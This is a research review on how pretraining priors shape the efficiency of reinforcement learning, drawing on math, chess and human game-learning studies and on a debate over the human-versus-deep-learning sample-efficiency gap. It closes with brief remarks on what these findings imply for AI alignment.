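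After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K problems, and reinforcement learning raised this to about 18%. By 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone worked about as well as the usual supervised fine-tuning, with one worked solution per problem, followed by reinforcement learning. A common rule for matching pretraining text to model size recommends about 20 billion tokens for this model, so reinforcement learning became useful well before pretraining would normally end.

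With 4 to 10 billion tokens of pretraining, some runs failed to improve, depending on the random seed, and the 18% figure excludes those runs. Some of the gain may also have come from format. The reward covered formatting as well as correctness, and before reinforcement learning the researchers tested the checkpoints with eight worked examples in the prompt, because the checkpoints could not reliably follow instructions without them.

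A useful forecast came from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 48% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts (its pass@32). Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterward, which agrees with the coverage theory.

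On harder competition problems, reinforcement learning alone did less well compared with supervised fine-tuning. A model four times as large scored higher but gained no more from reinforcement learning. The smaller model gained substantially more when its pretraining included an additional 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used publicly released checkpoints of OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights, to compare the effects of reinforcement learning at different points in its pretraining on mostly web text. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, 500 steps of reinforcement learning on arithmetic word problems raised the model's score by an average of 0.4 percentage points. After 3.9 trillion tokens, the model still scored only 2.5% before reinforcement learning, but the same training raised its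 score by 79.5 points.

So 34 billion tokens of mostly web text were not enough for OLMo-2, while 4 billion tokens with a large share of mathematics were enough for the smaller model. The tests and training lengths differed, but this fits the finding that relevant text matters more than model size. The task also matters. After pretraining on 462 billion tokens, OLMo-2 reached 97.5% accuracy with reinforcement learning on questions about invented facts, where guessing gives 25%, but only 8.5% on arithmetic.

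The starting score alone poorly predicted these results. Two OLMo-2 checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on arithmetic reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs. Mao and colleagues measured the starting scores by having the model choose the most probable token at each step, so the scores don't measure how often the model would answer correctly across varied attempts.

### A scaling law from chess

Chess allows a more systematic measurement, because researchers can control everything the model has seen. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion weights, on up to 52 billion tokens of human games. The models learned to predict the next move, written as four tokens. The researchers removed every game that included a position from their puzzles, so the models could not have memorized the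 answers.

The researchers next used supervised fine-tuning on 33,000 puzzles to teach the models to write out several possible continuations, which a pretrained model had suggested, and choose one. They then trained models of four of the sizes by reinforcement learning on about 62,000 puzzles, starting from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining. The reward was 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

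The results from these 36 combinations fit the law

score = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − 20).

L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in new human games. N is the number of weights, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C is the number of arithmetic operations used in reinforcement learning. The function f gives the predicted score after 10²⁰ operations, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C.

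Pretraining loss predicted the ranking of the models' later scores almost perfectly. The absolute rank correlation was 0.93 after a small amount of reinforcement learning and 0.99 after 10²⁰ operations. The loss predicted these final scores better than it predicted the scores before reinforcement learning. The gain per tenfold increase rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of T, with a correlation of 0.84. Larger models also improved slightly faster, but the amount of pretraining text mattered more.

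The law implies that if two models have the same gain g and one is Δ points ahead because of a better prior, the other needs 10^(Δ/g) times as much reinforcement-learning computation to catch up. With a hypothetical gain of 5 points and a lead of 10, that is 100 times as much. A model with less pretraining would usually also have a smaller g, so it would need even more computation to catch up.

This straight-line relationship cannot continue indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100%. Shen and colleagues treat it as an approximation to the early part of an S-shaped curve, and it worked less well on easy puzzles that the stronger models had nearly mastered. Within its range, the law gave good predictions for runs left out of the fit, as long as their actual pretraining loss was used.

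The researchers also asked how to divide a fixed amount of computation between the stages. For the 20-million-weight model, the best share for reinforcement learning grew from 5% to 32% as the total budget increased, with the rest going to the earlier stages. With a small budget, most of the model's attempts at puzzles get no reward, so extra pretraining helps more than extra reinforcement learning. As pretraining continues, each further reduction in loss takes more text, while reinforcement learning becomes more productive because g grows, so the best share for reinforcement learning is larger.

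Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics. They pretrained a language model with 1 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens of largely mathematical text, then fine-tuned 14 checkpoints and trained them by reinforcement learning. Again, lower pretraining loss went with higher final scores, and the gain per tenfold increase in computation rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens. All 14 checkpoints came from one pretraining run, in which the loss fell as the number of tokens grew, so these results can't separate the effect of lower loss from the effect of more tokens.

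The exact coefficients from chess probably do not apply to language. The chess models had a vocabulary of 81 tokens, and each puzzle had a single correct solution that a program could check exactly.

### Improvement from random rewards

If a pretrained model already has much of an ability, even a reward that carries no information might bring it out. Shao and colleagues reported such a case in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards, randomly assigned rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. On the more recent AIME 2025 problems, the gains largely disappeared.

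Shao and colleagues suggested that the cause was a safeguard in the training algorithm that limits the proportion by which an update can change a token's probability. With a 20% limit, a token's probability can rise from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. Random rewards would then favor whatever the model already tends to do. For Qwen, that included reasoning in computer code, which apparently helped.

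The most serious objection is that Qwen's pretraining text may have contained the MATH500 test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that when the same Qwen model was trained on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have seen, correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards gave unstable results, and rewards for wrong answers made performance collapse. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), tests with partial problems suggest that training on incorrect rewards brought out memorized answers in Qwen models but not in Llama or OLMo.

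Memorized test problems cannot explain every case. Mao and colleagues also used newly generated problems, and random rewards sometimes helped OLMo-2 with those. The effect appeared once the model entered mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on more selective and task-focused text. At one mid-training checkpoint, the score rose an average of 26.8 points from 13.5%, mostly because four of eight runs reached at least 59%. But the average change varied widely across 12 checkpoints, from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three.

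*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), as Mao and colleagues summarize it, attributes such gains to the model's current accuracy, because a stronger model writes fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. To test this, Mao and colleagues took one checkpoint from the end of ordinary pretraining and another from early mid-training, and trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the mid-training checkpoint had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the pretraining checkpoint gained 2.9. The prior therefore affected what the network learned from the same experience, as well as which answers it produced.

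The model may have learned something shallow. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. Training with random rewards then raised the model's score on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the score never exceeded 23% in any evaluation. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned only to write out its answers more reliably, which also accounted for much of the benefit in the single-problem experiments.

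The choice of prompts also matters. Clay and colleagues reproduced Qwen's improvement with random rewards on 100 mathematics problems. When they used 10,000 varied chat prompts instead, Qwen barely improved on one mathematics test and got worse on another. Random rewards on 100 mathematics problems lowered a fine-tuned OLMo 3 model's GSM8K score from 86% to about 32%. Training repeatedly on the same problems seems to have strengthened whatever the model already tended to do on them, which helped only if that tendency was good.

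### Whether reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities

Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions that the base model could already produce. According to Qu's summary of their evidence, models trained with reinforcement learning did much better on a single attempt, but the base models often caught up when both had many attempts. Shen and colleagues note that the base models sometimes did better.

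Reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, so that it will almost certainly solve each at least once in 256 attempts. If training makes it always solve one problem and never the other, its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 50%, but the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

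Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32 when it followed supervised fine-tuning on the same problems. When they skipped the fine-tuning, both measures rose. They suggest that fine-tuning had already shown the model the solutions, so there were few new ones to find during reinforcement learning.

The chess experiments show both effects in one model. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves the model already favored. On harder puzzles, it more often raised correct moves from a probability below 5% into the model's top three choices, but it also reinforced more wrong moves. Reinforcement learning barely changed pass@16 for the larger models, and more pretraining often improved it more than further reinforcement learning did.

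In Qu's experiment, gains over many attempts were largest where solutions had been rare. The Qwen2.5 model trained on both operations and 300 examples combining them went from 53% to 97% on pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts. Qu also cites Yuan and colleagues (2025), who taught models two functions separately and withheld their combination. Reinforcement learning taught the models to combine the functions, and the skill carried over to new settings.

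Much of this dispute is about what counts as an existing ability. Before training, the Gemma model in Qu's experiment combined the operations successfully about once in 21,000 attempts, too rarely to be useful. Training raised that to nearly half of attempts, which could be called sharpening or learning depending on the definition. Either way, the few early successes made the training possible, and they came from the prior.

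### The missing control

In all these experiments, the model had learned from text, games or demonstrations before reinforcement learning began. To measure the full effect of that earlier training, researchers would need to train the same network from random weights, using only reinforcement learning with the same reward. A brief search of papers from June 2025 onward found no study that does this for a language agent at scale.

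Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroHero*, come closest. They trained language agents with 5 million to 50 million randomly initialized weights and no general pretraining. Each agent learned to imitate a larger language model's successful play in one environment, then practiced there by reinforcement learning. One environment was a text-based household game in which agents have to ask about details missing from their instructions. After imitating about 33,000 recorded decisions and then practicing, the agents completed an average of 74.4% of the test tasks in this game, compared with 67.9% for the larger model they had imitated.

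The researchers also trained an agent with 12.6 million weights to play Crafter, a Minecraft-like survival game with 22 possible achievements. After imitating about 4.4 million recorded decisions, the agent earned an average of 9.0 achievements per game. After 50 million decisions of practice, the number DQN used on one Atari game, it averaged 18.5. Extending the practice to 1 billion decisions raised the average only to 19.2. The published score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is 16.9, though that model played from text descriptions under a different test procedure.

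These results suggest that an agent can learn to use language in a narrow environment without broad pretraining of its own. But the agent imitated demonstrations from pretrained models, so it inherited some of what they had learned. None of the reported agents skipped the imitation stage, so we can't tell how much practice the demonstrations saved.

The main obstacle to training without imitation is finding the first reward. Even with the 81-token chess vocabulary, a network that chose tokens at random would write a particular four-token move about once in 43 million attempts. The odds would be far worse with an ordinary language model's vocabulary.

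Researchers could still run the missing control in chess by training a pretrained network and a randomly initialized one on the same puzzles and counting the attempts each needed to reach the same score. Both networks would be restricted to legal moves, as AlphaZero was. A typical position has around 30 legal moves, so a network choosing among them at random would solve a one-move puzzle about once in 30 attempts.

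## Comparisons with human learners and the dispute over what the gap shows

Every adult comes to a game with earlier learning, so researchers cannot compare people and agents that both start with none. They have instead made players' knowledge useless, or written some of it into a program. The results show that prior knowledge matters a great deal, but researchers still disagree about whether people also have a better learning algorithm than the agents.

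### Hiding what players know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, began with a small platform game in which a robot has to reach a princess. They told players nothing about the goal and gave feedback only at the end. Forty people finished in just under a minute on average, using about 3,000 key inputs. Another forty played the same game with new textures that disguised the ladders and dangers, and took two minutes and 6,500 inputs. An agent trained from scratch took about 4 million inputs on each version.

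The agent therefore needed about 1,300 times as many inputs as people did with the familiar pictures, and still about 600 times as many without them.

For the main experiment, the researchers built a larger game in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door. A different group of 120 people played each version.

| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
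| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured space, with every platform and ladder different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues about objects hidden together | about 20 | about 40 |

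Rotating the screen so that things fell sideways, or reversing the arrow keys, raised the time to about three minutes.

The pictures helped partly by showing players the order of the steps. Nearly everyone in the original game took the key before trying the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were plain blocks. Random exploration is bad at finding such sequences, so the theory predicts that a prior should save the most practice on them.

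Decoy blocks and mismatched textures hurt players' performance more than plain blocks did. The general assumptions that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike therefore seem to matter more than knowing what a key is for. Dubey and colleagues note that infants acquire these assumptions within their first months, well before they learn what particular objects do.

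Hiding the cues might also have made the screen harder for any learner to read. To check this, the researchers trained agents on altered versions of the small game. A standard algorithm came nowhere near a solution in 10 million steps, so they used one with an added curiosity reward for situations that the agent predicts badly. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to it. When similar things looked different, it needed nearly twice as many steps. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which applies the same visual filters everywhere on the screen. Even an agent with random weights can thus have a small prior in its design. (The averages include only runs that succeeded, so they don't show whether a change made failure more common.)

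The 20-minute result cannot separate the effect of knowledge that players retained from the effect of a better way of learning. At the pace of the small game, 20 minutes is about 60,000 inputs, and the researchers considered the large game too hard for the agents of the time. But the players still knew that things fall and that the left key moves a character left, and many said they got through by memorizing the route. Many others gave up, so the average may understate the difficulty.

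Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game, so they missed rewards hidden in empty space. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Building the knowledge in

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, wrote some basic human assumptions into a program called EMPA, which learns explicit rules instead of training a neural network. EMPA receives a list of the objects on the screen and their positions. It assumes that objects belong to classes, that members of a class behave alike, and that objects affect each other only on contact, and in the same way each time.

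EMPA combines three processes:

1. **Modeling.** It considers possible rules for how each class moves, what happens when two classes touch, and what ends the game. Given the states s and actions a so far, it scores each set of rules θ by Bayes's rule, p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) · p(θ).
2. **Exploring.** It makes plans to bring together classes that it has not yet seen touch.
3. **Planning.** It simulates actions under the most probable rules and values the resulting states by V = R_G + R_SG + R_GG. The three terms reward reaching a goal, reaching a subgoal, and getting closer to either.

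With ten classes of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible sets of rules, so identifying one takes about 125 bits. EMPA gives each set the same prior probability, so the prior's strength comes from excluding everything the rules cannot express, such as objects that act at a distance. The agent has only 45 pairs of different classes to try, and one contact often reveals what a pair does. Each contact can eliminate a huge number of possible sets of rules, while a failed attempt in the earlier ten-move example eliminates only one sequence.

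The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games that resemble Atari games but are simpler. People saw only colored blocks, and the instructions told them which keys they could use but not what the keys did. The measure of learning efficiency was

κ = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken).

People generally finished within 1,000 actions. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of theirs on 79 of the 90 games, and it did better than people on about two thirds of all 90. DDQN, an improved version of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, players fetch a key while avoiding dangerous creatures. People and EMPA could finish it within 500 steps, while DDQN took 100,000 steps to win four levels and had not won the fifth after a million.

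EMPA needed its exploration and planning as well as its knowledge of objects. When the researchers replaced its exploration with random moves, or removed parts of its planning, there were many games in which it failed to win a single level. The assumptions reduce the amount of practice the agent needs largely because they guide what it tries next.

These games suited EMPA unusually well because their designers wrote them in the same description language that EMPA uses for its rules. EMPA is also given the objects in each game, whereas agents like DDQN normally have to learn to find them in an image. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work where its assumptions fit less closely. The experiment shows that a strong prior can remove a thousandfold gap in a narrow class of games, but it leaves open where people's priors come from and whether a neural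 network with similar priors would learn as fast.

### Giving a competent player a new goal

Both experiments measured competence, meaning how quickly players learned to win. On shaping, *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* conjectures that people can switch goals in Frostbite with little or no further learning because they use a model of the game to plan toward the new goal.

EMPA has this structure, so a programmer could change R_G, the reward for reaching a goal, without erasing what EMPA has learned about the objects. Tsividis and colleagues suggest goals such as losing as fast as possible, or touching each type of object once to show someone how the game works. They did not test these goals, but the design explains how EMPA could adopt them with little additional data.

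If the conjecture is right, an agent could be easy to redirect without having learned from people, as long as it stores its knowledge of the world separately from its goal. DQN does not store them separately. Someone must still express the new goal in terms the agent's model contains. EMPA's model has objects and contacts, so it is easy to specify "touch each type once" but not "play politely".

### Knoche's case for priors

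Samuel Knoche's 2026 LessWrong essay, *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, applies the argument about priors to deep learning as a whole. He argues that comparisons usually set a person with years of earlier learning against a network with random weights, so a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice amount to fine-tuning. Shunyu Yao's essay *The Second Half* (2025) also ranks priors above algorithms in importance.

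Knoche cites experiments by Dubey and colleagues as evidence, and a commenter also cited EMPA. Another commenter objected that EMPA is not a deep learning system and so cannot explain why deep learning is slow. Someone replied that EMPA shows known methods can match people when the methods have informative priors, so there is less need to suppose that people use a special algorithm. This argument is reasonable for simple games with fixed rules, but EMPA is weaker evidence about driving or language.

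Knoche also emphasizes planning with a learned model of the world, as EfficientZero V2 and Dreamer 4 do, and the low price of text, which gave developers little reason to use less of it. He notes that repeating the same text up to four times works almost as well as using four times as much new text.

One of his examples is a prior learned without human data. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on patterns from cellular automata, which are grids whose cells change according to a rule about their neighbors. Each sequence followed a different random rule, so the model had to work out the rule from what came before. After 160 million tokens of this, it learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. It also did better than a model whose first stage used 1.6 billion tokens of web text. Practice at inferring rules can evidently serve as a prior for language, although this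 gain explains very little of the gap with people.

### How much size could explain

The brain has about 150 trillion synapses. Knoche calculates that if one synapse corresponds to one weight, the brain is about 15 times the rumored size of one of the largest language models. Larger networks need less data to predict text equally well, so some of the human advantage may come from the brain's size.

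Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast host who wrote *The data black hole at the center of AI*, replies that this can save only about a factor of ten. His argument uses the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ.

L is the prediction loss, N the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. The limit follows in three steps:

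- If developers divide their computation between N and D in the best way, then A/Nᵅ = (β/α) · B/Dᵝ.
- With infinitely many weights, the term A/Nᵅ disappears. The term B/Dᵝ can then grow by a factor of 1 + β/α without raising the loss.
- The data needed therefore falls by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the original estimates, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this comes to about 8.5. Patel estimates the human advantage at a factor of thousands to millions, so size would explain only a small part of it.

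However, the limit applies to average prediction loss, and a modest improvement in loss can come with a larger improvement in learning new tasks. In the chess experiments, models with more pretraining gained more from each increase in reinforcement learning. Patel's calculation is a good reason to doubt that model size alone closes the gap, but it doesn't directly set a minimum for how many examples a large model might need to learn a new skill.

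*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on gwern.net, proposes that brains generalize well because they are far larger than their data requires and learn in very large steps from a small, varied and carefully filtered set of experiences. If so, training artificial networks differently could give them similar abilities.

### Byrnes on equal data

Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI alignment and the brain, agrees that comparing 30 hours of driving lessons with a company's entire training data is unfair. He proposes giving both learners the same data. A general learning algorithm would spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then get 30 hours in a car. He argues that no existing algorithm would learn to drive that way, since if one could, a company would already have used it in place of its far more laborious method.

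The argument depends on what companies would have found practical. Knoche replies that the model might be too large for a car's computer. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion weights at four bits each, and a small model may need more data to reach the same performance. He gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Even this optimistic estimate leaves a large gap after the model is enlarged. If he means two years of continuous driving, that is nearly 600 times as much practice as 30 hours. Knoche also accepts that some ideas are still missing, especially for training world models that generalize to new situations.

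They also disagree about whether to count imagined practice. AlphaZero played roughly 40 million games. Byrnes argues that if a later program needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and played the rest in its own model, the full 40 million would still be important for understanding how the system learns. He adds that when people remember or imagine, they pay less attention to their senses, so imagined practice replaces new experience rather than adding to it.

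The 100 real games are the right figure for a robot that can break, because they determine the cost and risk of training. The imagined games also matter when comparing learning algorithms, since a learner that needs 40 million of them learns little from each. EfficientZero's two hours of Atari play are therefore strong evidence that an agent can learn from little real experience, but weaker evidence that it learns as a person does. Nobody knows how many situations a person simulates while learning a game. A commenter suggested that most of this simulation might be unconscious and much faster than real time, which Byrnes finds implausible.

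### Sensory data and evolution

A person's own prior data is difficult to count. Patel estimates that someone hears and reads about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Knoche replies that children also learn from what they see, and estimates the visual data up to age 12:

- 1 million nerve fibers × 10 bits a second × 1.2 for the second eye = 12 million bits a second
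- 12 million bits × 200 million waking seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits
- 40 trillion tokens of text × 4 bits = 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits

By this estimate, a child receives about 15 times as much information through the eyes as a large text corpus contains. Much of it must be redundant, because one moment usually looks much like the next.

Patel and Byrnes both object that people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else. Byrnes extends the point to deafblind people, and Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in even less language than his estimate. This is a strong objection to explaining human learning by the volume of visual data. But it doesn't make sensory experience irrelevant, since blind children still learn by touching and moving things and from the results of their own actions.

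Evolution might have supplied a prior before birth, but Patel argues that the genome is too small to hold anything like a pretrained network. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but three billion base pairs at two bits each take up only about 750 megabytes, which strengthens his point. He suggests that evolution is more likely to have found good settings and learning goals than to have stored what a model learns in pretraining.

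A small prior can save a lot of practice. A compact set of assumptions about objects, contact and goals let EMPA learn its 90 games roughly as fast as people do. The human genome is too small to store a library of facts and skills, but it might encode similar assumptions, or dispositions that lead an infant to learn them early.

### Data needs after pretraining

Patel's best evidence that prior knowledge alone doesn't explain the gap comes from language models, which already have such knowledge from pretraining. He says they still need large numbers of specialists' examples and repeated attempts to learn each new skill, whereas a programmer does not need 100 professors to learn another programming language. If pretraining did for a model what evolution and childhood do for a person, the model should learn new skills with as few examples and attempts as an educated adult.

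Knoche points out that a pretrained model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once, and can follow a project's conventions within a session. Knoche's claim and Patel's are compatible if they concern different kinds of change. Following conventions is close to behavior shaping, whereas much of the commercial training Patel describes is meant to build competence at professional work.

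Patel's evidence is therefore consistent with the finding that a few thousand examples can change a model's manner. It suggests either that pretraining is a worse prior for new skills than a human upbringing, or that current algorithms make worse use of pretraining than people make of their upbringing, but we can't tell which from payments to specialists. Knoche accepts that models might continue to need 100 times as much data as people, but argues that they could still automate many jobs because a developer trains a model once and then runs many copies.

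### Companies betting on experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, expect human data to become less important. In their 2025 paper on the "Era of Experience", they predict that agents will acquire superhuman abilities mainly from their own experience, and that this experience will eventually far exceed the human data used to train today's systems (The Decoder, *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*). In an interview reported by Folha de Pernambuco, Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided a shortcut, and learning from experience to a renewable source (*Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*).

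This prediction depends on experience being plentiful, so it could hold even if agents need a great deal of data to learn. The results in Go support it, but AlphaStar played poorly without human games, which suggests that an agent that never imitates people needs some other way to reach its first rewards.

Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company trying to build such agents. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Three of the six new cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar. Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company, says in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the system will use no pretraining or imitation and will learn from its own actions in "a world built to teach it."

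That would be the most ambitious attempt yet at training from scratch, but so far the only confirmed news is about money, staff and equipment. The company had no established commercial product in April, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026). In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

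Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with Khurram Javed, his former student. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and wants an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts. Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarizes their view that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so agents have to keep learning as they act. If they are right, an agent that learns in a constructed world will still have much to learn outside it.

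### Inferences about alignment

Researchers' views on what causes the gap affect what they expect of future systems. Byrnes guesses that a single consumer gaming processor could be enough to train human-level AI from scratch, based mostly on his estimate of how much computation the brain performs. If so, controls on large data centers would offer little protection. Knoche expects most ways of saving data to require extra computation, since planning, replay and imagined practice all take processing time, so he thinks such controls will remain relevant to training. Yarrow Bouchard, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that human-level AI is not close, because nobody knows how to eliminate the gap.

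Knoche says that systems which plan and learn inside a world model have meaningfully different safety properties from those that do not. He urges alignment researchers to study the world-model systems before developers deploy them widely, and considers reward function design a promising subject. His remark is about safety in general, not the number of examples needed to change behavior, but it supports caution about assuming that an agent trained mainly by reward will be as easy to steer as a language model, which has already seen many examples of human behavior in pretraining.

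There is also some reason to expect any capable agent to acquire a usable prior. Tsividis and colleagues, who study cognition rather than alignment, suspect that any system that learns new tasks as well as people do will have, or greatly benefit from, built-in or learned assumptions like EMPA's. Such assumptions could help an agent learn new tasks quickly, and perhaps adopt new goals quickly too.

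The prior's contents would still determine which behaviors developers could teach with little feedback. An agent that had learned only about objects and movement might need little feedback to walk with a limp. To make it polite, its developers would first have to give it enough experience of people to learn what politeness is.
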